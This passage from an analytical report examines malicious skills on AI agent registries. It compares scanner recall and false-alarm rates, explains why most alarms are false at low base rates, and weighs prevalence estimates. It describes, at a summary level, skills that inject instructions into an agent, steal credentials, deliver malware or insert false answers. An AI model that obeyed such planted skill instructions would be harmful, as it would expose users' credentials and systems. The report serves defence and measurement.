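The rule is harder to accept in the case of AIR's June demonstration, which ran a harmless payload through agents whose owners hadn't agreed to take part. If that counts as taking control of the agents, the skill was malicious, even though AIR meant to expose a weakness. This is harsh on AIR but right for a registry, which can't rely on a stranger's good intentions when deciding whether to keep offering a skill. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing on volunteers' agents or by stating on the skill's page what the skill will do.

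## How well scanners tell harmful skills from useful ones

A registry that receives hundreds of skills a day can't have a person study each one, so it relies mostly on scanners. A scanner has the skill's files, and sometimes a record of what the skill did in a test, but it has to infer what the author intended and what the user agreed to. In most published tests, scanners that catch nearly all malicious skills also flag many good ones, and scanners that rarely raise false alarms miss most malicious skills.

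### Four kinds of check

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | The skill's instructions and scripts | A list of matches, each with a severity, and often a risk score | Harmful requests in ordinary prose that match no rule |
| Language model | The same files, or excerpts from them | A verdict such as safe, suspicious or malicious, usually with reasons | Harm in software or web pages that the skill fetches later |
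| Sandbox run | The skill, a sample request and fake credentials | A log of file, program and network activity, which a rule, a model or a person then judges | Harm that the sample request doesn't set off, or that leaves no trace in the log, such as a false answer |
| Monitoring in use | What the agent fetches or is about to do during real work | Permission, a block or a question to the user | Harm through steps that look like part of the job |

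Scanning for fixed patterns is fast and takes little computing power, but it detects wording, not purpose. Liu and colleagues found a scanner that reported code injection whenever a script used a standard Python function for preparing text searches, because the function is named "compile" and the rule matched any function with that name.

Scanners that use a language model can check whether a step makes sense for the task, but they take longer than pattern scanners. In tests reported in *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), pattern scanners took less than a second per skill, and scanners that used a language model took 7 to 97 seconds.

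Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, measured how much a sandbox run adds by giving the same group of language models different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 benign skills.

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill text only | 54 | 21 |
| Text and pattern matches | 28 | 3 |
| Text and sandbox log | 63 | 5 |
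| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox log made the largest difference, but running the skill may not be the only reason. The agent in the sandbox was Claude Opus 4.8, with instructions to skip anything dangerous and record why, so the log included the opinion of a model probably stronger than the ones that gave the verdict. Each skill ran only once, for at most five minutes.

Monitoring agents as they run has the least published evidence. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, reviews an agent's actions as they happen. The tool SkillGate (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead checks skill text when the agent installs it or receives it from an MCP server. It can catch a harmful page that did not exist when a registry reviewed the skill, but it doesn't monitor what the agent does afterwards.

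### MalSkillBench

To compare scanners, researchers need skills already known to be malicious or benign. Guo and colleagues released MalSkillBench, a collection of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills, in June 2026 because the existing public collections were small and repetitive.

Only 703 of the malicious skills were found in the wild. The researchers started from public reports, looked for other skills by the same accounts, and recovered deleted versions from repository histories. Two researchers then checked each skill by hand. Most of the 703 deliver malware, and 247 target cryptocurrency. One account is responsible for 78% of those 247.

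Another 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners. The remaining 3,214 are synthetic, and the researchers made them in four steps:

1. A language model took a real benign skill and added a harmful behaviour based on a known malicious package or prompt injection. The targets covered 108 combinations of method, behaviour and position in the skill.
2. An agent used the skill in a sandbox, on a request that matched its advertised purpose, while monitoring software recorded what happened.
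3. The skill passed if the record contained a sign of the intended harm, or if a second language model was at least 70% confident that the harm had occurred.
4. If the skill failed, the first model received an explanation and tried again, up to three times.

Of 3,757 candidates, 85.6% passed. Attacks written in code passed more often (94.5%) than attacks written in prose (75.8%). Guo and colleagues call the collection "runtime-verified", but this is a weaker guarantee for the prose attacks, because they also passed if the agent noticed and refused the harmful instruction. Some of them may never have worked on any agent.

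Guo and colleagues then tested 12 scanner set-ups. In the table, recall is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign skills that it flagged. F1 combines recall (R) and precision (P) as 2PR / (P + R), so F1 is high only if both are.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full | Patterns and model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 88.6% |
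| Cisco Skill Scanner, with model | Patterns and model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 80.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Model | 86.6% | 15.5% | 85.6% |
| SkillScan-Security | Patterns | 84.0% | 63.6% | 67.6% |
| LLM Guard | Model | 44.6% | 30.4% | 50.9% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static | Patterns | 35.6% | 9.6% | 49.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Patterns | 28.7% | 2.1% | 43.8% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, static | Patterns | 28.7% | 13.7% | 40.2% |
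| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% | 35.5% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor, static | Patterns | 18.6% | 5.7% | 29.9% |
| SkillScan | Patterns | 14.5% | 6.1% | 24.0% |
| Skill Security Scan | Patterns | 8.7% | 21.5% | 13.3% |

The three best scanners all use a language model. Sentry's full scanner caught 97.6% of the prose attacks, so the detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on prompt injection. Other scanners do have this weakness. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the code attacks but 74.8% of the prose attacks, and only 35.8% of the skills that insert false or biased content into an agent's answers.

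The ranking changes on the 703 wild skills, where VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% to 87.9% because most of those skills deliver malware that antivirus engines already detect. VirusTotal catches 99.3% of the skills that deliver malware but only 9.1% of those that steal credentials directly. A test on wild skills alone would therefore make it look like one of the best scanners.

The benign skills are ClawHub's most downloaded, and all had passed the registry's own screening. Choosing popular skills is sensible because a false alarm on one affects the most people. But using only screened skills may understate the false-alarm rate of any scanner that agrees with ClawHub's screening, because the screening had already removed some of the harmless skills that the scanner would wrongly flag.

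Guo and colleagues also tested older tools made for software packages or for prompt injection. Some missed most of the malicious skills, and others flagged nearly everything, including one that flagged all 7,944 skills. Combining a tool of each kind didn't help, because they check code and prose separately and the evidence of harm is often in how the two fit together.

### Three later detectors

Three research teams published new detectors between June and September 2026. Each reduces the amount of text that a language model has to judge.

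Etteib and colleagues (June) scan skills using attention, a measure of how strongly a language model draws on each part of a text. A small model reads the whole skill, and the five passages that draw the most attention go to a larger model for a verdict. They reason that an instruction must hold the agent's attention to have any effect.

SkillGate (July) first checks files against 530 patterns. It treats a file with no match as safe and otherwise sends the text around each match to a language model. The patterns alone caught 90% of the malicious skills in its test but flagged 27.1% of the benign ones. Adding the model reduced the share of benign skills flagged to 1.13%, but also reduced the share of malicious skills caught to 76.9%.

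SkillLite (September) is designed for small models that run on the user's own computer, so private code can stay there. Ordinary software first collects every sensitive step in the skill. The model then identifies the skill's purpose and the steps that purpose requires, and judges the rest.

| Detector | Malicious and benign test skills | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based | 21 and 120, with planted attacks | 52.4% | 0% |
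| SkillGate | 150 handwritten and 1,500 real | 76.9% | 1.1% |
| SkillLite | 3,944 and 4,000 (MalSkillBench) | 86.9% | 5.1% |
| SkillLite | 2,863 and 1,643 (SkillTrustBench) | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| SkillLite | 157 and 299 from the wild | 73.7% | 4.8% |

These rows can't be used to rank the scanners because the test skills differ so much. The detector in the first row was tested on only 21 malicious skills and caught 11. SkillGate's false alarms ranged from 7 to 24 across three runs on the same files. Liu and colleagues confirmed the 157 wild skills in the last row as malicious, but later reviewers rejected or doubted about two in five of them, so some of SkillLite's apparent misses may be correct.

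Cisco's scanner shows how much a score depends on the test. Five measurements of its pattern-only version give very different results:

| Tested by | Test skills | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 malicious, 60 benign | 91% | 55% |
| Guo and colleagues | MalSkillBench | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Ou and colleagues | MalSkillBench | 25.7% | 12.0% |
| Ou and colleagues | The 157 wild skills, 299 benign | 7.2% | 4.4% |
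| Wang and colleagues | 839 malicious, 545 benign | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The last row comes from *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which merged 13 public collections. The results differ partly because the teams counted alarms differently. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any single alert, while Wang and colleagues counted only severe ones and scanned only the instruction files. The two teams that used MalSkillBench also got different results, perhaps because they used different versions or settings.

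Wang and colleagues also trained simple text classifiers on their merged collection. The best classifier flagged 9.4% of benign skills when the test skills came from the same sources as the training skills, and 62.4% when they came from sources it hadn't seen. It had probably learned the style of each collection as well as the signs of an attack. A new scanner's score on familiar data may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform on another registry.

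Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills from live registries with their detector for about $34. This scan and a second one, in which the larger model read every skill in full, together flagged 359 skills. Two reviewers agreed that 131 were malicious and 27 were false alarms. Another 80 were tools for attacking systems, and the reviewers couldn't agree on the remaining 121.

The reported precision of 83% (131 of 158) leaves out the attack tools and the disputed cases. Counting every flagged skill and treating the attack tools as false alarms would put precision between 36% and 70%, depending on how the disputed cases are classified. That is still good for such a large scan.

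The team's comparison with other scanners is less useful. It used 78 of the reviewed skills, 65 of them malicious. The new detector caught 62 of the malicious skills, Cisco's scanner 10 and NVIDIA's SkillSpector 13. But the sample included only skills that the team's own scans had flagged, so the new detector was almost certain to do best.

### Why most alarms are false

About half the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious, but the share on a registry may be far below 1%. If so, a flagged skill is more likely to be a false alarm on the registry than in the benchmark, even if the scanner works equally well in both places.

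Suppose that 160 of 100,000 skills are malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and that a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The two scanner rates are assumptions for this example, not measurements of any product.

- The scanner flags 90% of the 160 malicious skills, which is 144.
- It also flags 5% of the 99,840 good skills, which is 4,992.
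- Of its 5,136 alarms, 144 are right, or about 2.8%.

In general, if p is the share of skills that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Good skills outnumber malicious ones by 624 to 1, so even a small false-positive rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. For half its alarms to be correct, a scanner that catches 90% of malicious skills could wrongly flag only about one good skill in 700.

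The example is close to what Liu and colleagues found in practice. They report that static checks alone had a precision of at most 1.1%, an upper limit that assumes the checks caught all 157 malicious skills. At that precision, the checks would have flagged around 14,000 skills in total.

The formula also shows why a detector's published precision can mislead. SkillGate's precision was 87.5% in a test where one skill in 11 was malicious. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision on the imaginary registry would be about 10%. Sentry's full scanner, the best in Guo and colleagues' test, would have a precision under 1% on that registry.

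A scanner like the one in the example is still useful for deciding what to examine first. Without it, a reviewer would have to open 625 skills on average to find a malicious one. With it, they would have to open only about 36 flagged skills. Among the skills that pass, about one in 5,900 is malicious. The low share of flagged skills that are malicious (2.8%) is a problem mainly if a registry blocks every flagged skill automatically, because it would then block nearly 5,000 skills from honest authors to stop 144 attacks.

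Etteib and colleagues' scan shows that a detector can keep false alarms rare enough, with at most 228 among nearly 135,000 skills, or about one in 590. But they set the detector to flag skills only at very high confidence, and at that setting it had missed almost half of the planted attacks in the laboratory.

### SkillSpector on one company's plugins

NVIDIA's SkillSpector is a popular open-source scanner for skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports 12,900 GitHub stars for it, compared with 4,100 for AI-Infra-Guard. SkillSpector can check for patterns alone or also use a language model.

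*A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes running SkillSpector's pattern-only mode on the skills installed at Workloft, a small company. Workloft had written six of them, and the other 47 came bundled with tools it used every day. SkillSpector rated 15 skills as safe, 23 as needing caution, and 15 as "do not install". Almost all of the skills marked "do not install" were official plugins from the tools' vendors, including one that helps users write new skills.

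SkillSpector raised a prompt injection alarm over a passage that protected the agent against prompt injection. The passage quoted a typical malicious phrase in an instruction to ignore any such text, and SkillSpector's rule matched the quotation. Test scripts set off another alarm, for exfiltration, because they read settings and started other programs, as test scripts normally do.

The company repeated the exercise in November on 107 skills, plugins and groups of settings. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) report that they examined all 276 findings that SkillSpector rated high or critical and judged 269 to be false alarms. The other seven were accurate warnings about risky but non-malicious practices, such as old skills that made the agent open a credentials file directly. Blocking everything with a high or critical finding would have excluded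 41 of the 107 harmless items.

They also planted ten malicious skills of their own, and the same rule blocked nine. SkillSpector's default verdict, which depends on an overall score, would have let four of the ten through.

These tests are very small. They cover one company's software, the staff who ran the scans also judged the results, and ten homemade attacks provide little evidence about real ones. The tests can't establish SkillSpector's general false-alarm rate, and its language-model mode might have done better. But they show that official plugins can trigger the same rules as malware, so a user who obeyed every warning would lose useful tools.

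### What no scanner can settle

Better engineering should improve these scores, but it can't produce a scanner that is always right. In the 1980s, the computer virus researcher Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus.

The proof is by contradiction. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then spreads if the result is "harmless" and does nothing if the result is "virus". The detector would be wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector can't exist. The same argument works with stealing credentials in place of spreading, so it also covers the scripts in a skill.

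Cohen's result rules out a scanner that always gives an answer and is never wrong, but it doesn't limit how many real skills a scanner can classify correctly. A scanner could catch every malicious skill by rejecting everything it couldn't prove safe, though it would then reject many good ones.

A more practical obstacle for skills is that a scanner that checks them before installation can't take into account what the user will later ask the agent to do. Copying the folder that holds a user's login keys is proper if the user asked the agent to move everything to a new laptop, but it is theft or a serious mistake if the user asked it to sort some photographs.

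Guo and colleagues trace most of the scanners' errors to this problem, because whether an action is harmful depends on whether the advertised task justifies it. One false alarm that Truong-Le and colleagues examined involved a research tool that sent a key to an online service because it needed the key to use that service. Their own sandbox evidence fell below the threshold for malware, but the final verdict was still "malware", with a score of 92 out of 100.

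The skill's stated purpose is the best substitute for the user's request. When Ou and colleagues removed the step in which SkillLite works out that purpose, its recall on SkillTrustBench fell from 96.1% to 29.2%. But a skill's author can write a false description, or one so broad that it would justify almost anything.

A check made while the agent is working can take the actual request into account, though users rarely spell out everything they want.

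## How common malicious skills are

The example in the last section assumed that 0.16% of skills are malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Other published rates are as high as 18.5%. The rates differ so much because researchers looked at different collections of skills and counted different things as malicious.

Three of the rates are for ClawHub in its first months: Koi's, discussed earlier; Snyk's, from *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026); and the one from *ClawdPwned*, an audit for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published the results of ClawHub's own checks at the end of May. ESET's *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026) and *MalSkills* (2026), which describes a new detector, cover several registries.

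| Study | Date | Source of skills | Sample | What counted as malicious | Method | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 98,380 | Harmful behaviour with signs of intent | Scan, sandbox run, review by two people | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | March 2026 | Seven registries | 150,108 | Reviewers' verdict | Scan, then manual review | 400 | 0.27% |
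| Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | ClawHub | 67,453 | ClawHub's "malicious" verdict | Language model using scanner results and other evidence | 206 | 0.3% |
| ESET | March to May 2026 | Popular repositories | Almost 900,000 | Anything ESET blocked as malicious, including some attack tools | ESET's scanning systems | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk | Up to 3 February 2026 | ClawHub, past and present | 3,984 | Malware, data theft and similar | Scan, then manual review of some flagged skills | 76 | 1.9% |
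| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | ClawHub | 2,556 | "Likely malicious" | Check against a standard list of risks | 49 | 1.9% |
| Koi | 1 February 2026 | ClawHub | 2,857 | Malware, backdoors and credential theft | Audit by an AI agent, checked by a researcher | 341 | 11.9% |
| VirusTotal | October 2026 | Skills submitted to VirusTotal | 35,878 | Harmful code or instructions | VirusTotal's analysis | 6,637 | 18.5% |

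### One campaign on one registry

Koi and Snyk examined the same registry within days of each other, but Koi's rate is six times as high. One campaign, ClawHavoc, accounts for 335 of Koi's 341 malicious skills. Without it, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among the other 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to ESET's rate. Koi's 11.9% was a fair description of ClawHub on 1 February, but it mostly reflected one group's repeated uploads of nearly identical skills. A single actor can also strongly affect a low rate. Without the 85 brand imitations from one actor, Liu and colleagues' rate would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%.

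Snyk's scanners flagged 534 skills (13.4%) for at least one critical issue, such as a download from an untrusted source. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues didn't have time to review them all by hand, so their 76 confirmed cases are a minimum. Many of the unreviewed skills may have belonged to ClawHavoc, which would explain why 13.4% is so close to Koi's figure, but the paper doesn't include enough evidence to confirm this.

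The 1.9% in *ClawdPwned* probably matches Snyk's 1.9% only by coincidence, since one figure counts confirmed cases and the other counts likely ones. One of the 49 skills helps its user manipulate votes with multiple accounts, which harms other people and not the installer. The abstract also reports that 92.4% of the malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, but 92.4% of 49 is 45.3 skills, so the percentage must describe some other group.

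Unit 42 cites a higher figure from the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks.

### Removals, growth and selection

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on a registry of more than 10,700, or about 7.7%. By 31 May, the rate was 0.3% according to ClawHub's own checks. The criteria had changed, so the two rates are only roughly comparable, but much of the fall can be explained without a change in attackers' behaviour, because ClawHub had grown more than twentyfold since Koi's first audit. If all 341 malicious skills from that audit had stayed and no others had been added, growth alone would have cut the rate to 0.5%.

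Removing malicious skills from the registry lowers the count further. Koc and colleagues counted only skills that were still public, whereas Snyk used a historical copy of the registry that included deleted ones. A count made just after a clean-up will therefore be low even if many people had already installed the deleted skills.

Between March and May, the number of skills ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000. The number it had scanned rose faster, from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the share blocked fell from 1% to about 0.3%.

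VirusTotal's rate is the highest because people chose which skills to submit to it for malware scanning. In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) reported a steady rise during 2026 in submitted skill files with risky or malicious instructions, but cautioned that not all were necessarily harmful. The rise could reflect more malware, more skills or more worried users.

### Suspicion and proof

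Every figure below describes the same 67,453 skills from Koc and colleagues' data, and only the label changes.

| What is counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| ClawHub's verdict is "malicious" | 0.3% |
| All three scanners raise an alarm | 0.7% |
| The pattern scanner raises an alarm | 6.6% |
| VirusTotal raises an alarm | 7.75% |
| ClawHub's verdict is "suspicious" | 37.8% |
| SkillSpector raises an alarm | 48.7% |
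| At least one scanner raises an alarm | 52.8% |

Security scanners had flagged more than half of the skills on ClawHub, but "suspicious" means only that a user should review the skill before trusting it. One suspicious skill, a controller for Roku television devices, came from a known OpenClaw maintainer who hadn't properly disclosed all the ways it could receive commands. Of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged, ClawHub judged only 150 to be malicious.

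Koc and colleagues do not treat any of these figures as the true rate, because a language model gave the verdicts and the published data include no human labels to check them against. Two of the six researchers work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and four for NVIDIA. *Context Matters* (2026) reaches a similar view of the skills.sh registry, where high failure rates on some scanners suggest that many skills are wrongly labelled malicious.

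The lower figures also depend on how "malicious" is defined. ESET counts tools for attacking company networks, which authorised testers also use. It also counts a video-scoring skill that reads the user's API key and could later be changed to steal it, though an earlier ESET post put what appears to be the same skill in a "gray area". ClawHub labels as malicious a browser tool that openly helps its users get past websites' defences against bots, which may justify a ban but doesn't steal from those users.

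Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills, and reviewers confirmed 131 as malicious (0.10%). Counting only the 82 that hid a harmful payload behind an innocent cover story, the rate would be 0.06%. Including the 80 attack tools that the reviewers classed separately would bring it to 0.16%.

Manual review makes a count more credible but usually leaves it too low, because reviewers see only what a scanner has flagged. *MalSkills* reports that reviewers rejected 220 of its detector's 620 alarms and confirmed the other 400 skills as malicious. Of those 400, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that already had security checks.

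### How a vulnerability rate turns into a malware rate

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,132 skills in December 2025 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. It shares four authors with the study that found 157 malicious skills, and both used the same two registries. Its rate is about 160 times as high because this earlier study looked for anything that might be dangerous, whether or not anyone meant harm.

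Its 26.1% has three parts:

- 12.8% of skills had only low-severity problems, such as relying on outside software without fixing its version.
- 8.1% had medium-severity patterns, such as sending data to an outside address, which could be careless or deliberate.
- 5.2% had high-severity patterns, which the abstract describes as "strongly suggesting malicious intent".

The description of the last group is too strong. The researchers assigned a severity to each pattern in advance and gave each skill the rating of its most severe pattern, so nobody had judged the intent behind most of these skills. One high-severity pattern was collecting keys from environment variables, but legitimate skills often need to read a key this way. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports systematic false alarms for skills that read their own key to call their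 own service.

Liu, Wang and colleagues examined the 87 highest-risk skills by hand and found clear signs of malice in 23, about a quarter. Those 23 are 0.07% of the whole sample, though there may be other malicious skills among those nobody reviewed.

A reader can easily go from "26.1% of skills have a vulnerability" to "a quarter of skills are dangerous", and then to "a quarter of skills are malicious". The paper warns that the figure should be interpreted as "patterns warranting review", but this warning is in the discussion of limitations, while the figure is in the abstract.

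The true rate could also be higher than the study suggests, because Liu, Wang and colleagues had to exclude 7,353 skills, 17.3% of those they first collected, whose repositories had disappeared. They suspect that malicious skills were overrepresented among these, which is plausible, but people also delete repositories for ordinary reasons.

A stricter test found far fewer vulnerabilities. For *Scan Before You Install* (2026), three independent analysts checked a scanner's findings on 2,197 skills. They confirmed 41 distinct vulnerabilities, and the researchers demonstrated a working attack on each. The analysts rated only one finding as high severity. The result doesn't refute the 26.1% figure, because this scanner looked for a narrower range of problems, but it shows how much a vulnerability rate depends on the proof required.

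### Listings, installations and victims

All the rates so far count listings. A user's risk depends more on what people install. If nᵢ is the number of times people have installed skill i, the malicious share of installations is

(sum of nᵢ over malicious skills) / (sum of nᵢ over all skills).

Suppose a registry lists 1,000 skills, three of them malicious, and each of the other 997 has 100 installations. If each malicious skill has two installations, the three account for 6 of 99,706 installations, or 0.006%. If one of them reaches a trending list and gets 5,000 installations, the malicious share rises to 4.8%. In both cases, 0.3% of the listed skills are malicious.

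Nobody has published a reliable version of this figure, partly because installation counts, such as those for the copied Paperclip skills, don't show how many different people installed a skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw malicious skills that had substantial download counts before they were removed, but warn that such counts can be artificial.

An installation also doesn't mean that anyone lost anything, since the theft can fail at a later step. AIR's test skill, which The Next Web reported had reached 26,000 agents, was harmless by design. Headlines can obscure the difference between installations and losses. TechRadar reported the Paperclip copies' 1.7 million downloads under the headline *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, although Zenity Labs had said that the number of victims was unknown.

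There is little evidence of actual theft. Liu and colleagues' sandbox recorded skills sending out fake credentials, which proves that the skills could steal but not that they had stolen from a user. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the security company Acronis's count of malicious skills, not of infected computers. None of the rates in the first table measures victims either. Attackers have published working credential stealers, some with many recorded downloads, but the number of people who lost credentials as a result could be anywhere from a handful to many thousands.

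Malware in general offers a rough comparison. Unit 42 examined 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12 had reached computers in real use (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*). That 3% can't be applied to skills, because registries actively offer them to users, but it shows that a malicious file may never reach a victim.

ESET's products already log attempts to install harmful skills on customers' computers. Security companies could use such logs to report the number of blocked attempts per thousand installations. That rate would be more useful to users than another count of listings, even though ESET's customers aren't typical of everyone who uses an agent.

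### The number a user needs

No study estimates how likely a skill is to steal from the person who installs it, given who published it and what that person's agent can access. For someone deciding whether to install a skill, the closest substitute is the recent rate of confirmed malicious skills on large registries, roughly 0.1% to 0.3%. The 11.9% figure is out of date, VirusTotal's 18.5% comes from a selected sample, and the 26.1% figure measures something else.

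Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) expressed ESET's count as "1 in 300". That figure summarizes the listings fairly, but it would match a user's own risk only if the user chose skills at random. At that rate, a person who installed 20 random skills would have about a 6% chance of getting at least one that ESET would block.

Attackers disguise malicious skills as tools that people are likely to search for. Koi's first audit found 57 malicious skills posing as YouTube tools and 33 posing as tools for Solana, a cryptocurrency. Anyone looking for either kind of tool on ClawHub that week faced a much higher risk than average. The risk would usually have been below average for someone installing a skill directly from the repository of a company they already trusted.

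A skill's popularity is weak evidence that it is safe. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, reports that Snyk's scanners found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, a registry that now lists more than a million. If 3% of popular skills were malicious, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in 20, so the result can't show that popular skills are safer than the 0.3% average. Zenity has since found a malicious skill in the top 150 of a popular registry.

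The possible loss matters as much as the odds. A risk of 1 in 300 may be acceptable for an agent that can only access a folder of backed-up photographs, but it is much too high for one that has credentials for a company's cloud accounts. In that case, the user should read the skill before using it or have someone else do so.
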